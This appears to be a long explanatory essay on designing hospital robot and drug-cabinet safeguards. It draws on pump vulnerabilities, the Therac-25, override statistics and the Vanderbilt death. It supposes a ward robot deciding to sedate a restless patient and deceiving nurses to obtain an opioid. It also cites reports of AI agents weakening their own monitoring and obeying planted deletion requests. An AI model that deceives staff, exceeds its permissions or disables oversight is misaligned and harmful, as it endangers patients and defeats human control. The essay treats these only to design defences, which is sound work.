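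Changes in breathing give an earlier warning. *The effect of capnography on the incidence of hypoxia during sedation* reports a randomised trial in which monitoring the carbon dioxide in patients' breath cut the rate of severe low oxygen from 14.2 to 5.4 percent. No monitored patient developed low oxygen without an earlier change in breathing. But staff intervened with 86 percent of the monitored patients, compared with 30 percent of the others. The patients were sedated for endoscopy and staff responded to the readings themselves, so the trial is stronger evidence for monitoring than for an automatic stop.

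An automatic stop also suits only some drugs. A patient can usually manage without a painkiller for a few minutes, but one whose blood pressure depends on an infusion may not survive an interruption. For that patient, the pump should sound an alarm and keep running.

### Divide the work

To give an infusion, someone has to bring the drug, open its container, connect it to the patient and start the pump. A hospital can make sure that no single robot can do all four steps. For example, it can use a delivery robot that has no arm to connect a bag, and give bedside robots no access to drugs.

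Hospitals have long divided drug work among doctors, pharmacists and nurses, but that history does not show how much the division itself protects patients. In the Nashville case, at least four people in the pharmacy handled or checked the drug, and the error passed through every step after the first. Dividing the work stops one person from doing everything, but the next person may still miss a mistake.

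A hospital should list everything its robots can do and make sure that the combined list lacks at least one step essential to giving a lethal drug. In practice, a person has to do that step. Checking each robot separately is not enough, because if one can bring and open a drug and another can connect and start it, together they can do everything. This could happen if the same attacker controls both robots, or if one unknowingly helps the other carry out a harmful plan.

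### One ward with two robots

Suppose a ward has a delivery robot and a bedside robot. The delivery robot has no arm and carries supplies from the pharmacy in drawers that only staff can open. The bedside robot has a light arm. It fetches water and blankets, picks up things that patients drop, and calls a nurse when an alarm sounds. The table shows sensible permissions for six dangerous items.

| Item | Who may move it | Who may open it | Who may connect it | Who may start it |
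|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opioids | Delivery robot, one patient's doses at a time | Two nurses | Nurse | Nurse sets the pump; patient presses the button |
| Insulin | Delivery robot, single doses only | Nurse | Nurse | Nurse |
| Potassium | Delivery robot, ready-diluted bags only | Nurse | Nurse | Nurse |
| Pump controls | Nurse | Nurse | Nurse | Nurse |
| Oxygen | Nurse or porter | Nurse | Nurse | Nurse |
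| Sharps | Delivery robot, sealed packs only | Nurse | Nurse | Nurse |

For pumps, "open" means unlocking the control panel, and for oxygen it means uncovering the valve. "Start" also covers changing and stopping, because switching off a patient's oxygen can be as dangerous as giving the wrong drug. For sharps, the last two columns mean attaching a needle and using it. Nurses put used needles straight into a fixed bin that the bedside robot can't reach into.

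The ward gives the bedside robot no dangerous items, because it is the only robot with an arm and it spends its time next to patients. It therefore does not appear in the table. The delivery robot appears only in the second column. Even if both robots were misaligned or hijacked, they would still need a nurse to open, connect and start a drug.

The ward could also let the bedside robot start infusions that a nurse had already connected. The nurse would still open the drug and connect it, so the robots together would still be unable to do those two steps. But the bedside robot could then choose any dose up to the pump's hard limit, and a dose below that limit could kill some patients. It would be safer if the robot could start the infusion only at the rate in the doctor's order and could not change the order or the rate.

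Suppose the bedside robot has been told to keep the ward quiet at night, and its AI decides to sedate a restless patient with an opioid.

1. The robot asks the pharmacy for the drug. The pharmacy sends opioids only if a doctor has ordered them and a pharmacist has approved the order. If the patient has no order, the attempt stops here.
2. If the patient does have an order for pain relief, the delivery robot brings the next dose in a locked drawer. The bedside robot can't open the drawer, so it can't give the drug itself.
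3. The robot tells a nurse that the patient is in pain and needs the drug now. Two nurses have to open the drawer, and both can look at the patient, the order and the time of the last dose. If they see that the patient is restless but not in pain, the attempt stops here.
4. If the nurses believe the robot, they connect the drug and start it. The patient gets an unnecessary dose, but only the amount that the doctor ordered. If the patient's breathing slows dangerously, the pump should pause.

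A locked drawer can't stop a robot from deceiving the nurses. If they believe it, the patient's safety depends on a small dose, the pump's limits and the nurses' attention. A false order in the patient's record would be more dangerous than a request from the robot, because the dose would match the order. The ward should also treat a request for opioids from a robot that fetches blankets as a warning sign, since the robot has no reason to ask for them.

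### What a robot's own cabinet account should allow

The delivery robot on this ward doesn't need an account on a dispensing cabinet, because pharmacy staff load its drawers. Some hospitals may want robots to collect drugs from cabinets themselves, especially if BD and Diligent's plans to use robots in pharmacy succeed. It would be a mistake to give those robots a copy of a nurse's account, even though that would be the quickest way to set this up.

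Nurses have broad access because they may need almost any drug at short notice, and many cabinets let them take certain drugs before a pharmacist has reviewed the order. A robot making planned deliveries needs neither broad access nor permission to take drugs before review. If a cabinet holds 200 products and tonight's deliveries require 30, an account copied from a nurse's might also give the robot access to the 170 it doesn't need.

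A copy of a nurse's account would also give the robot the nurse's access without the professional training, watchful colleagues and fear of prison that restrain most nurses.

A nurse using a fingerprint reader normally has to be at the cabinet, but a robot proves its identity with a digital key, which an attacker who broke into its software might be able to copy. A hospital can reduce this risk by making the cabinet accept the key only when a separate sensor confirms that the robot is in front of it.

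If a robot used a nurse's account, the records would show that the nurse took the drugs. Investigators might suspect the nurse, or fail to notice that the same robot had handled every dose that went missing. Each robot therefore needs its own account, and so does each copy of the same model.

The robot's account should start with no permissions. For each errand, the pharmacy could allow the robot to collect one sealed item for one named patient, within a short period, and only if the item matched a current order. The cabinet would put the item directly into the robot's locked drawer, and the permission would expire immediately. The robot could not look through the stock, take a substitute, change a count or return a drug. It also could not approve its own request or act as the second person required for someone else's.

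If the robot asked for anything else, the cabinet would refuse, alert the pharmacist and suspend the robot's account until someone had investigated. A nurse who often asked for the wrong item might just be busy, and suspending the nurse could delay treatment for the whole ward. Suspending the robot would require a person to collect the drugs during the investigation.

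## What keeps the limits out of the robot's own control?

A limit restrains a robot only if neither the robot nor anyone who has hijacked it can change the limit. One way to check is to suppose that an attacker has replaced all the robot's software and knows every password stored on it. A connector of the wrong shape would still not fit, but the attacker could remove a dose limit stored in a computer file if any of those passwords allowed editing the file. Many limits on medical equipment are stored in such files, and some pumps have accepted new limits from any device on the hospital network.

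### The Therac-25

The best-known case of software replacing physical limits is the Therac-25, a machine that treated cancer with beams of electrons or X-rays. Hospitals and clinics had only 11 of the machines, but in six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987, they gave patients massive overdoses, causing deaths and serious injuries (Leveson and Turner, 1993, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*).

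An earlier model, the Therac-20, had mechanical interlocks and separate circuits that monitored the electron beam. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), left some of this hardware out of the Therac-25 and relied more on software. The software set up the machine for each treatment, monitored its condition and turned on the beam. Parts of the software shared stored data without proper coordination, so what the machine did could depend on the exact timing of events. These timing faults played an important part in the accidents.

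The Therac-20 contained the same software error that investigators linked to two Therac-25 overdoses in Tyler, Texas, but the error injured nobody on the Therac-20 because hardware interlocks limited its effect. This is very good evidence for interlocks, although it is not a controlled experiment because the two machines differed in other ways. The interlocks worked even though nobody knew about the error, but they also hid it, and engineers recognised the problem in the Therac-20 only after the Therac-25 had hurt people. A hospital should therefore investigate every time an interlock stops a robot, even if no patient was in danger.

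AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors and put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without justifying the figure. After the second overdose, in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL blamed a faulty switch, modified it and told users that the machine was now safer. Four more overdoses followed. Canadian regulators had asked for additional hardware interlocks before any of those four, but AECL added hardware safeguards only after the 1987 recall.

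Leveson and Turner conclude that with complex software "there will always be another bug", so the whole system has to be safe despite software errors. They warn against blaming the software alone, because the manufacturer's slow response and poor investigations also contributed.

Leveson returned to the subject in *The Therac-25* (2017) and found that manufacturers still often replaced hardware backups with software. Where they kept a hardware backup, software often controlled it. A hospital buying a robot should check for this, because an emergency stop button whose signal passes through the robot's main computer may not work when that computer is the problem.

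### When a dose limit is a file

The Therac-25's software let operators change some of the interlock limits. A smart pump's hard limits can also be changed, because they are entries in the drug library, which pharmacists need to update.

CISA's *Hospira LifeCare PCA Infusion System Vulnerabilities* (2015) describes flaws that Billy Rios, an independent researcher, found in a pump for patient-controlled pain relief. The pump could accept drug libraries, software updates and new settings from an unauthorised source. Hospira had reported 55,000 LifeCare PCA3 and PCA5 pumps in use worldwide, according to MD+DI's *FDA*. The government had been working with the company on the flaws since May 2014, but a year later the corrected version was still awaiting FDA review and had no release date.

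Suppose someone used such a flaw to raise the hard limit for the invented drug from 20 units an hour to 200. If a nurse then entered 50 by mistake, the pump would start. The nurse would have no reason to suspect that the limit had changed, and the pump's log would show an ordinary infusion. Hospitals usually load the same library onto many pumps, so one altered file could raise the limit on every pump in a ward.

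Hospira said that nobody could operate the LifeCare pump remotely, because a clinician had to stand at the pump and enter the dose. This was a real safeguard, but a hospital would remove it by letting a robot press the buttons. An attacker could then give a patient an overdose by changing the pump's drug library to allow the dose and hijacking the robot to enter it, though neither step would be enough alone.

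Another Hospira pump, the Symbiq, had a more serious flaw. The American Hospital Association (2015) carried an FDA alert warning that an unauthorised user could reach the pump through a hospital's network and change the dose. The FDA strongly encouraged hospitals to switch to other pumps as soon as possible. GCVE's database entry *CVE-2015-3956* (2019) lists the Symbiq and two older Hospira models as accepting drug libraries and commands from devices that had not proved their identity. The newer Plum 360 did not have this flaw.

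Two researchers at the security company McAfee found similar problems in equipment from another manufacturer, B. Braun. The flaws could have let an attacker change a pump's settings or replace correct data with false data, according to CISA's *B. Braun Infusomat Space Large Volume Pump (Update A)* (2021). They were in the parts that connect the pumps to a network, including a battery pack with built-in Wi-Fi. B. Braun issued software updates and advised hospitals to keep pumps on a separate part of the network that the internet and unauthorised users can't reach. In 2023 CISA published another flaw in the same battery pack (*B. Braun Battery Pack SP with Wi-Fi*), but an attacker would have had to log in first to exploit it.

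FDA's *Cybersecurity* lists the agency's alerts about medical devices from 2013 to January 2025, which cover the LifeCare and Symbiq pumps but not the B. Braun equipment. The agency knows of no injury or death from a cyberattack in the listed cases, and of no one deliberately targeting a device in clinical use. This is only partly reassuring, because an altered limit might leave little evidence, and investigators could easily mistake the resulting overdose for a nurse's error.

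American law has included a section on the cybersecurity of medical devices since March 2023. The FDA issued guidance for manufacturers in June 2025 and replaced it in February 2026 with *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*. The guidance isn't binding, and because it covers what manufacturers submit before they sell a device, it does little for the pumps that hospitals already own. A hospital planning to use robots near its pumps should check each pump model against the published alerts and confirm that its pumps have the fixes.

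### Two checks that fail together

A hospital might add a second limit in case the first fails. For example, a cabinet could release only one dose, and a pump could have a capped flow rate. The second limit adds much less protection if the same thing can defeat both. Two safeguards are *independent* if the failure of one doesn't make the other more likely to fail. To get close to this, a hospital has to give them separate power, networks, credentials and people.

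A sensor and a brake that both depend on the robot's battery can fail together when the battery does. A brake that grips when it loses power avoids this. If a cabinet and a pump take their settings from the same server, an attacker who controls the server controls both. A pump that pauses when a patient's oxygen falls relies on readings sent over the network from a monitor, and a false reading could keep it running. In January 2025 the FDA warned of security flaws in two models of patient monitor.

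If one administrator's credentials (the passwords, badges or digital keys that prove who someone is) can change the settings of both the cabinet and the pump, anyone who steals them can defeat both limits. One person's mistake can also affect both. A pharmacist who misremembers a drug's concentration may enter the same wrong figure in the cabinet's records and in the drug library, so comparing the two would not reveal the error.

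The effect on safety is large. Suppose each of two checks fails once in every 100 dangerous requests. If they are independent, both fail on the same request once in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01). Now suppose that a tenth of each check's failures have a cause that disables both. Writing *p* for the failure rate of each check and *c* for the shared fraction, the chance that both fail is:

*cp* + [(1 − *c*)*p*]² = 0.001 + 0.000081 ≈ 0.0011

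That is about once in 1,000, or roughly ten times as often as if the checks were independent. Nearly all of it comes from the shared cause.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Both checks fail |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 5,050 |
| 10% | 1 in 925 |
| 50% | 1 in 199 |
| 100% | 1 in 100 |

If the shared cause also disabled a third check, adding that check would improve the failure rate only from one in 925 to one in 999. Keeping two checks but cutting the fraction of failures that are shared from 10 percent to 1 percent would improve it to one in 5,050, so a hospital with money for another check may do better to spend it on separating the two it has.

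These figures cover only accidental failures. An attacker, or a misaligned robot that can plan, would look for a weakness that both locks share. If one stolen password opens both, it doesn't matter how rarely they fail by accident.

Leveson also distrusts such calculations for software in general. They tend to omit whatever is hard to measure, as AECL's did, and to leave managers convinced that an accident can't happen. She points to the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which accepts only verifiable evidence, such as measurements and test results, not predicted probabilities. As of 2017, the Navy had lost no submarine in the programme in 54 years, after losing one every three years on average before it began. Other improvements may have helped, but the record shows that engineers can run a very safe system without estimating how likely each disaster is. A hospital therefore has good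 reason to separate two safeguards because of the arithmetic, but not to rely on it when deciding whether a robot is safe enough.

A second AI model used to check the first may miss the same dangerous request if both are copies of one model or were trained on similar data. A fixed rule, such as a limit of one sealed item per order, is less likely to fail in the same cases as the robot.

### Keeping an AI agent's permissions outside the model

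Li and Zhao (2026) argue in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* that developers should stop relying on a model to limit its own actions, because the same action can be harmless or harmful depending on who authorised it. For example, an instruction to delete a user's account looks the same whether the account's owner or an attacker wrote it. The same is true of the order to increase a patient's oxygen in Nakao and Takemoto's simulated ward. Li and Zhao argue that the text a model reads generally doesn't contain the information needed to tell the harmless case from the harmful one, so training can't reliably teach the model to do so.

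They propose *least privilege*, an old principle of computer security under which a program gets only the access its task requires. A separate program holds the list of what the agent may do. It compares each action with the list and allows the action, narrows it or refers it to a person. If a delivery robot requested six vials from a cabinet when the order was for one, the program could release one or call a pharmacist, regardless of why the robot requested six.

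Li and Zhao cite evidence that models are poor at restraining themselves. In one study, developers had trained a model to resist malicious instructions, but when attackers planted a request to delete an account, it complied 78 percent of the time. The original model, without that training, refused. In another study, with no attacker involved, agents used only the access they needed in fewer than 15 percent of requests. One reason was that the most powerful tools often required the fewest details, which made them the easiest to use. If a cabinet has a simple command to open a drawer and a longer one to release a named item for a named patient, a robot may well choose the simple one, so the hospital should remove the drawer command from the robot's account.

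Li and Zhao go further and suggest that external checks are a reason to remove the defences that developers train into models. This would be a mistake in a hospital, because an external check can block a forbidden action but can't make a robot answer an alarm or deliver a drug on time. A well-behaved model would therefore still prevent some harm. Li and Zhao also acknowledge unsolved problems, including how to specify permissions for open-ended work and how often the checks would block legitimate actions. Both problems are easier to solve for a robot that runs a few kinds of errand than for a general assistant.

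Scientific facilities already use AI agents to run expensive and sometimes dangerous equipment. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) draws on experience at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray research centre at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois. It treats an agent that controls an instrument as a "fallible operator". Wherever possible, the equipment's built-in software or control system should enforce limits on exposure and on how far and how fast parts can move, rejecting any request outside those limits before it reaches the hardware. The existing machine-protection systems keep their authority over the agent, and a human operator can override it immediately.

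They also recommend a gateway, a separate checkpoint between the agent's computer and the control system. By default, the agent can only read measurements through it. The facility lets the agent change particular settings when a task requires it, and no change to the agent's code can lift the restriction. A hospital could use the same arrangement for a robot that needs to know whether an infusion has finished. The gateway would let the robot read the pump's status but block any commands to the pump.

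Another of their rules, which suits hospitals well, is that an agent's statement that it has completed an action, or that someone approved one, must not replace the official record. If a robot tells a cabinet that a nurse has approved a withdrawal, the cabinet should check for the nurse's own approval.

These recommendations come from engineers' practical experience, which is weaker evidence than a test against an agent trying to get round the limits. Patient care also differs from running scientific instruments, because a facility that stops an experiment usually loses only time, while stopping treatment can harm a patient.

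Where a check runs matters as much as its rules. The checks that Wang and colleagues built into Thea, their robot control system, are a sound defence against a model that makes bad decisions, but an attacker who took over the robot's computer might be able to remove them. A gateway on separate equipment and a limit inside the pump would both remain, provided the robot had no password for either. Monitoring software needs the same separation. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

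### What it takes to change a limit

A limit can be a physical shape, an electronic circuit or a piece of software. The table compares them, counting a circuit as electronic only if it contains no rewritable software. Many devices that look like simple electronics contain such software, so a hospital should ask the manufacturer whether a device has it.

| | Mechanical | Electronic | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
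| Example | A feeding syringe that doesn't fit an intravenous line | A circuit that cuts a robot's motor above a set speed | A hard limit in a drug library |
| What it takes to change | Replacing the part | Opening the device and altering the circuit | Editing a file, sometimes over a network |
| How many one person can change at once | One | One | Possibly every connected device |
| What is lost if nobody can update it | The ability to suit new equipment or unusual patients | The ability to correct a badly chosen limit | Bug fixes, security fixes and new drugs |

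Mechanical limits are the hardest for a robot to change, and a remote attacker can't change them at all. Hospitals also find them hard to correct, as the decades-long replacement of Luer connectors shows. Security flaws in hardware can be just as slow to fix. After CISA published flaws in Fresenius Kabi's Agilia pumps in December 2021, the company found that about 1,200 pumps would need hardware changes and told users to rely on temporary measures until it could replace those pumps.

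Sealing all software against change would be dangerous too. In February 2026 the FDA gave its most serious recall classification to faults in another Fresenius Kabi pump, the Ivenix, that could interrupt or delay treatment. The remedy was a software update, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA flags critical software issue in infusion pumps*. Until hospitals installed it, they had to keep the pumps plugged in during use and avoid typing a rate that began with two zeros, which could freeze the screen. If the software had been sealed, hospitals would have had to keep using these workarounds or buy new pumps.

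A drug library that nobody could update would soon lack new drugs. Nurses would have to give those drugs in basic mode, without any dose limit, so blocking all changes to the library could leave patients less protected.

One compromise is to put a fixed limit above the editable one, but on a general-purpose pump the fixed limit has to be very high. If the pump sometimes has to give plain fluids at 500 millilitres an hour, a mechanical cap at that speed would still allow 1,000 units an hour of the invented drug, which is 50 times its hard limit. A pump reserved for that drug could be capped at 10 millilitres an hour, or 20 units, which would match the hard limit and hold even if someone altered the library. However, the hospital would need more pumps, and the cap would allow more than 20 units an hour if the solution in the bag were stronger than its label stated.

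Another compromise is to allow updates but make them harder to forge. A pump can require a digital signature, a code that shows who issued a file and that nobody has altered it since. CISA attributed one of the B. Braun flaws to the lack of such signatures on critical data. A signature doesn't help if the pharmacist signed a library with a mistake in it. It also doesn't help if an attacker has stolen the signing key, so the key should be on a computer that no robot can reach.

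The pump could also require a person to turn a key on its case before it accepts a new library. At three minutes a pump, a hospital with 1,000 pumps would need 50 hours of staff time for each update. That is a lot of time for a routine monthly change, but fairly little for a change that raises a hard limit on a dangerous drug. Leveson recommends making it easy to put a system into a safe state and hard to take it out of one. Following that principle, a hospital could lower the limits in the robot's gateway over the network at any time, but require someone with a key to be present to raise them.

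## What happens when a limit blocks urgent treatment?

A limit that prevents misuse of a dangerous drug can also keep it from a patient who needs it within a minute. Rocuronium, for example, paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing. A doctor may need it immediately to put a breathing tube into a patient who is suffocating, but it would kill a patient whom nobody was helping to breathe. Hospitals therefore let staff bypass the limits in an emergency. Staff tend to start using the bypass for ordinary work, and the limits then protect fewer patients. The conflict is easier to manage with robots in one way, because a hospital can close the bypass to robots and leave it open to people, but this works only if a person is close enough to use it.

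### A trial of a near-hard stop

Strom and Schinnar (2011), in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, describe a trial that they and their colleagues ran at two Philadelphia hospitals. It concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. The researchers randomly assigned 1,971 trainee doctors and nurse practitioners to two groups. For one group, the computer refused an order for either drug if the patient was already taking the other. For the other group, a pharmacist phoned the prescriber to warn of the risk, which was the hospitals' existing practice.

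The block was nearly absolute, but prescribers could get past it by phoning the pharmacist or by entering on the screen that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia.

Prescribers abandoned the order, meaning they did not re-enter it within ten minutes, after 57 percent of the 194 blocks. In the comparison group, they abandoned 13.5 percent of 148 similar orders. But four patients in the blocked group got their treatment late or not at all. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient who should have had it as a precaution did not get it. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three days.

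The hospitals' ethics board stopped the trial about a month early because of these four cases, although the patients' records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused. The board had at first questioned whether the trial was ethical, because it was sure the block would work and did not want to withhold it from the comparison group.

The trial doesn't show that the block did more harm than good, because nobody counted the bleeds it prevented. Four of the 52 patients it affected, or about one in 13, had a delay. Prescribers gave up 111 of the 194 blocked orders, compared with about 26 if they had given them up at the comparison group's rate. The block therefore stopped about 85 extra orders, or 21 for each delay. It could have been worthwhile even if only a few of those orders would have led to a serious bleed. The ratio is uncertain because several of the orders could have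 been for the same patient.

The delays show that providing a way around the limit is not enough. Prescribers saw an on-screen message to contact the pharmacy if the patient urgently needed the antibiotic, but some patients still went without treatment for days. When a cabinet or pump blocks a robot's request, the hospital needs to hand the request to a named person, because a robot that moves on to its next task could leave a patient without a drug.

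The block also became less effective after the first three months. Prescribers may have learned to get round it, as nurses do with pump limits.

Later research has mostly measured how alerts affect prescribing rather than patients' health. Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, reviewed 69 studies of prescribing alerts of all kinds. Prescribing improved in 58 of them, but only 11 reported how patients fared. Seven of the 11 found a benefit, such as fewer falls or a shorter stay in intensive care, and one found more infections after surgery. Prescribing improved in 8 of the 13 randomised trials, compared with 50 of the 56 other studies. Most of the studies in the review had weak methods.

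TechTarget reports on a review that looked only at hard stops. In one of the reviewed studies, staff probably accepted the hard stops because they were rare. The reviewers recommend that hospitals carefully assess possible harms and test the design with users before introducing a hard stop. Hard stops that applied only to robots would rarely interrupt staff, so a hospital could use many more of them.

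### Why drug cabinets have an override

A nurse at a dispensing cabinet normally sees only the drugs that a doctor has ordered for the patient and a pharmacist has approved. The cabinet's override lets the nurse take a drug before the pharmacist has reviewed the order. Unlike overriding a pump's warning, this gives access to drugs that the cabinet would otherwise keep locked.

Hospitals differ in how often staff use overrides. At five Yale New Haven hospitals, overrides made up 0.78 percent of withdrawals in early fiscal 2022, according to Drug Topics' *Toolkit to Evaluates Automated Dispensing Station Overrides*. In *Analyzing override patterns in automated dispensing systems*, Aguasca Adrover, Galindo San Segundo and colleagues counted 401 overrides among 6,845 withdrawals (5.9 percent) in one unit of a Spanish hospital in June 2025, or about 13 a day. At Yale New Haven's rate, the unit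 would have had fewer than two a day, few enough for a pharmacist to investigate each one.

Most of the Spanish overrides were not for emergencies. Aguasca Adrover and colleagues judged only 63 of the 401 justified. Staff used overrides most often to get paracetamol. None of the 14 overrides for capsules of omeprazole, which reduces stomach acid, was justified, but 12 of the 22 for morphine were.

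A low override rate doesn't prove that staff are using the override properly. *Analyzing override patterns in profiled automated dispensing cabinets* (Said, Joosub and colleagues, 2024) examined 664 overrides at a Saudi hospital. They made up 1.9 percent of withdrawals, well below the hospital's limit of 5 percent, but only three met every requirement. Many failed because paperwork was missing, which doesn't mean that the patient could have waited. But 11 percent of the overrides were for orders that weren't urgent, and about 35 were errors that nobody had recognised.

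Overrides don't always save time either. In one American children's emergency department in late 2019, pharmacists typically approved an order four minutes after the doctor entered it, and nurses gave the drug after eight minutes. Many of those nurses could have waited for the pharmacist's approval without delaying the drug.

### The death at Vanderbilt

In December 2017, Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, needed a sedative before a scan. Her doctor ordered Versed, a brand of midazolam. Michigan Public's *As a nurse faces prison for a deadly error, her colleagues worry* (2022) uses court documents to describe what happened next. The nurse, RaDonda Vaught, typed "VE" into the drug cabinet but did not find Versed, because the cabinet was listing drugs by their generic names. She then used the override, which opened a much longer list,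 and typed "VE" again. This time the cabinet offered vecuronium, which, like rocuronium, causes paralysis.

Vaught took the vecuronium and injected it, missing or bypassing at least five warnings. Murphey stopped breathing and died the next day. A court later convicted Vaught of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect, although prosecutors did not allege that she intended harm.

Vaught did not need the emergency override that afternoon. A pharmacist had approved the order for the sedative ten minutes earlier, so she could have taken it out the normal way by searching for midazolam. The cabinet also displayed a message that overrides were for urgent orders.

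That message may have meant little to someone who used overrides all the time. Vaught told the state nursing board that Murphey's care alone had required at least 20 overrides in three days, and that the hospital had told nurses to use them because a new records system was delaying the cabinets. KFF Health News' *In Nurse’s Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears ‘Heavy’ Responsibility for Patient Death* reports that another former Vanderbilt nurse, testifying for the prosecution, also described delays at the cabinets in late 2017. But the hospital's medication safety officer testified that the problems had ended weeks before the death, according to a University of Florida case summary (2022). Habit could explain why nurses kept using the override after the cabinets were working again, but one case can't establish that.

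The override also gave Vaught access to far more than the one sedative she needed, including vecuronium, which stops patients from breathing. Lorie Brown, a former president of the American Association of Nurse Attorneys, told Michigan Public that nurses should never be able to get vecuronium by override. Vanderbilt removed it from the override list in early 2018 but kept rocuronium there, because staff might need that drug immediately in a resuscitation. Both positions are reasonable, and a hospital could satisfy both by keeping the paralysing drug in a sealed kit with the breathing tubes, where nobody would look for a sedative.

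The makers of drug cabinets responded by changing the search. Typing five letters instead of two would prevent almost all such mix-ups, according to Michael Cohen of ISMP, because few cabinets hold two drugs that begin with the same five. But a longer search can delay treatment. KFF Health News' *At US Hospitals, a Drug Mix-Up Is Just a Few Keystrokes Away* describes a nurse near Atlanta who spent almost 20 minutes looking for an anti-inflammatory drug, Solu-Medrol, because she had left out the hyphen. The pharmacy couldn't find it either. She eventually took it from an unpowered cart that the hospital kept for power cuts. The patient did not need the drug urgently, but another patient might have.

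A short list of drugs that the override can release would restrain a robot, whereas requiring it to type more letters of a drug's name would not, because it can spell the name. Pharmacy Purchasing & Products' *Establishing and Managing an ADM Override Compliance System* describes a hospital that approved particular drugs for release without an order, including concentrated glucose for dangerously low blood sugar and noradrenaline for a collapse in blood pressure. Because some of these drugs can kill, the list should be short for people, and robots should not be able to release any drugs by override.

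### Emergency access to patient records

Electronic patient records often have a similar emergency route, which hospitals call "breaking the glass", after the pane that covers a fire alarm. A doctor without normal access to a patient's record can open it by declaring a need, and the system logs this. The arrangement depends on people rarely breaking the glass and on someone checking when they do.

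Neither assumption held at a Norwegian hospital whose logs Rostad and Edsberg (2006) examined in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*. Staff used the exceptional route so often and so widely that Rostad and Edsberg concluded it was no longer exceptional. The logs were also too large to audit properly, so anyone who misused the route would have been hard to find.

A rarely used route can also go unmonitored. Australia's privacy regulator, the OAIC, surveyed clinics and pharmacies that, according to the system's data, had used emergency access to the national health record in 2022. Its *Handling of personal information* reports that 65 percent of respondents said they had not used emergency access at all. Only 37, or one in six, gave the correct number of uses. A robot or an attacker using such a route at one of those clinics would have had a good chance of going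 unnoticed.

Some systems make emergency access harder to overlook. Patients Know Best's *Access a patient record in an emergency (Break the glass access)* describes access that ends when the user logs out. Registered patients are notified by email, and the organisation's privacy officer receives a report. This is a better model for a drug cabinet than a log that someone might read later. However, a privacy officer can still deal with improper access to a record the next morning, when it would be too late for a pharmacist to act on a lethal drug withdrawal.

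### When stopping is dangerous

Engineers call the condition that a machine should enter after a fault its *safe state*. A microwave oven's safe state is off, and many industrial robots also stop. In a hospital, stopping a machine can kill a patient. A vasopressor infusion, for example, has to keep running to maintain the patient's blood pressure.

Blocking a robot should therefore not stop the patient's treatment. The table gives sensible defaults for three devices if a robot working with them loses its connection or staff suspend it.

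| Device | What it should keep doing | What a person must do next |
|---|---|---|
| Pump giving a vasopressor | Run at the rate a clinician last set | Replace the drug before it runs out |
| Ventilator | Breathe for the patient on the clinician's settings | Check the patient and the settings |
| Lifting hoist | Hold the patient's weight, with a brake that grips without power | Lower the patient by hand |

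An opioid pump is an exception, because it should still pause if the patient's breathing slows dangerously.

The pump and the ventilator should keep the setting a clinician chose, which may not be the latest one. If a hijacked robot raised the dose just before staff disconnected it, a pump that kept its latest setting would continue the overdose. But automatically returning to an older setting can also be dangerous, because the patient may have become sicker since then. The simplest solution is to prevent robots from changing these settings, so that the latest setting is always a clinician's.

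Leaving a pump running only buys time. The time left is:

time left (hours) = volume left (mL) ÷ flow rate (mL/h)

At its usual dose, the invented drug from the discussion of pumps runs at 2.5 millilitres an hour. If staff suspend the delivery robot when 1 millilitre is left in the syringe, they have 24 minutes to bring another syringe. When a hospital suspends a robot, it should immediately give someone a list of the robot's unfinished deliveries, with the most urgent first. The list should come from the pharmacy's computer, because the robot's own list might be false.

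The robot also needs a safe state of its own. If it is supporting a patient who is standing up, it must not let go or keep pulling. If it stops in a doorway, staff should be able to release its wheels and push it aside to get a resuscitation trolley through.

### Should only people hold the emergency override?

A hospital could let only people use the emergency override. Then neither a misaligned robot nor an attacker controlling one could get a drug from the cabinet by inventing an emergency.

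For the most dangerous drugs, this rule does almost no harm to patients. A paralysing drug helps a patient only if someone skilled is there to take over the breathing, and that person can open the cabinet. The rule does more harm when it covers rescue drugs that are much less dangerous. Drug Topics' *Which Emergency Medications Should Be Stocked in Automated Dispensing Cabinets?* reports that ISMP and ASHP both recommend keeping antidotes and other rescue drugs in ward cabinets. The antidote naloxone reverses an opioid overdose and would do far less harm if misused than the opioid itself. A hospital could reasonably let a robot carry naloxone to a nurse without waiting for a pharmacist.

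The rule also depends on the cabinet correctly identifying who is using it. *Nurses´ perceptions of automated dispensing cabinets* surveyed staff at a Finnish hospital. In the operating room, 49 of 52 nurses agreed that colleagues took drugs every day while someone else was logged in, as did 14 of 29 in intensive care. If a nurse walks away without logging out, a robot with an arm could use the nurse's override. The cabinet should require a fingerprint scan, which takes a second or two, for each emergency release.

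The main objection is that there may be nobody nearby. At night, one nurse may cover a long corridor. If a patient collapses, that nurse has to choose between staying with the patient and fetching the drug. A hospital could help in two ways without letting the robot override the limit on its own.

In a *time-limited release*, the nurse stays with the patient and authorises the cabinet to give the robot one sealed dose of one drug within the next few minutes. A *sealed emergency stock* is a small box near the beds that holds enough for one emergency and has a seal that shows if someone has opened it. The Atlanta hospital's unpowered cart unintentionally served a similar purpose.

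The table compares them with a nurse who goes to the cabinet. The assumed distances from the patient are 60 metres to the cabinet and 15 metres to the box. The nurse walks at 1.5 metres per second, and the robot, which starts at the bedside, travels at 1 metre per second. Using the cabinet takes 30 seconds, authorising the robot takes 15 and breaking the seal takes 10.

| Method | Time until the drug arrives | Time the nurse is away | What a harmful robot could get |
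|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse goes to the cabinet | 110 seconds | 110 seconds | Nothing |
| Time-limited release to the robot | 165 seconds | None | One sealed dose, if a nurse authorises it |
| Sealed stock near the beds | 30 seconds | 30 seconds | Everything in the box, if it can reach and open it |

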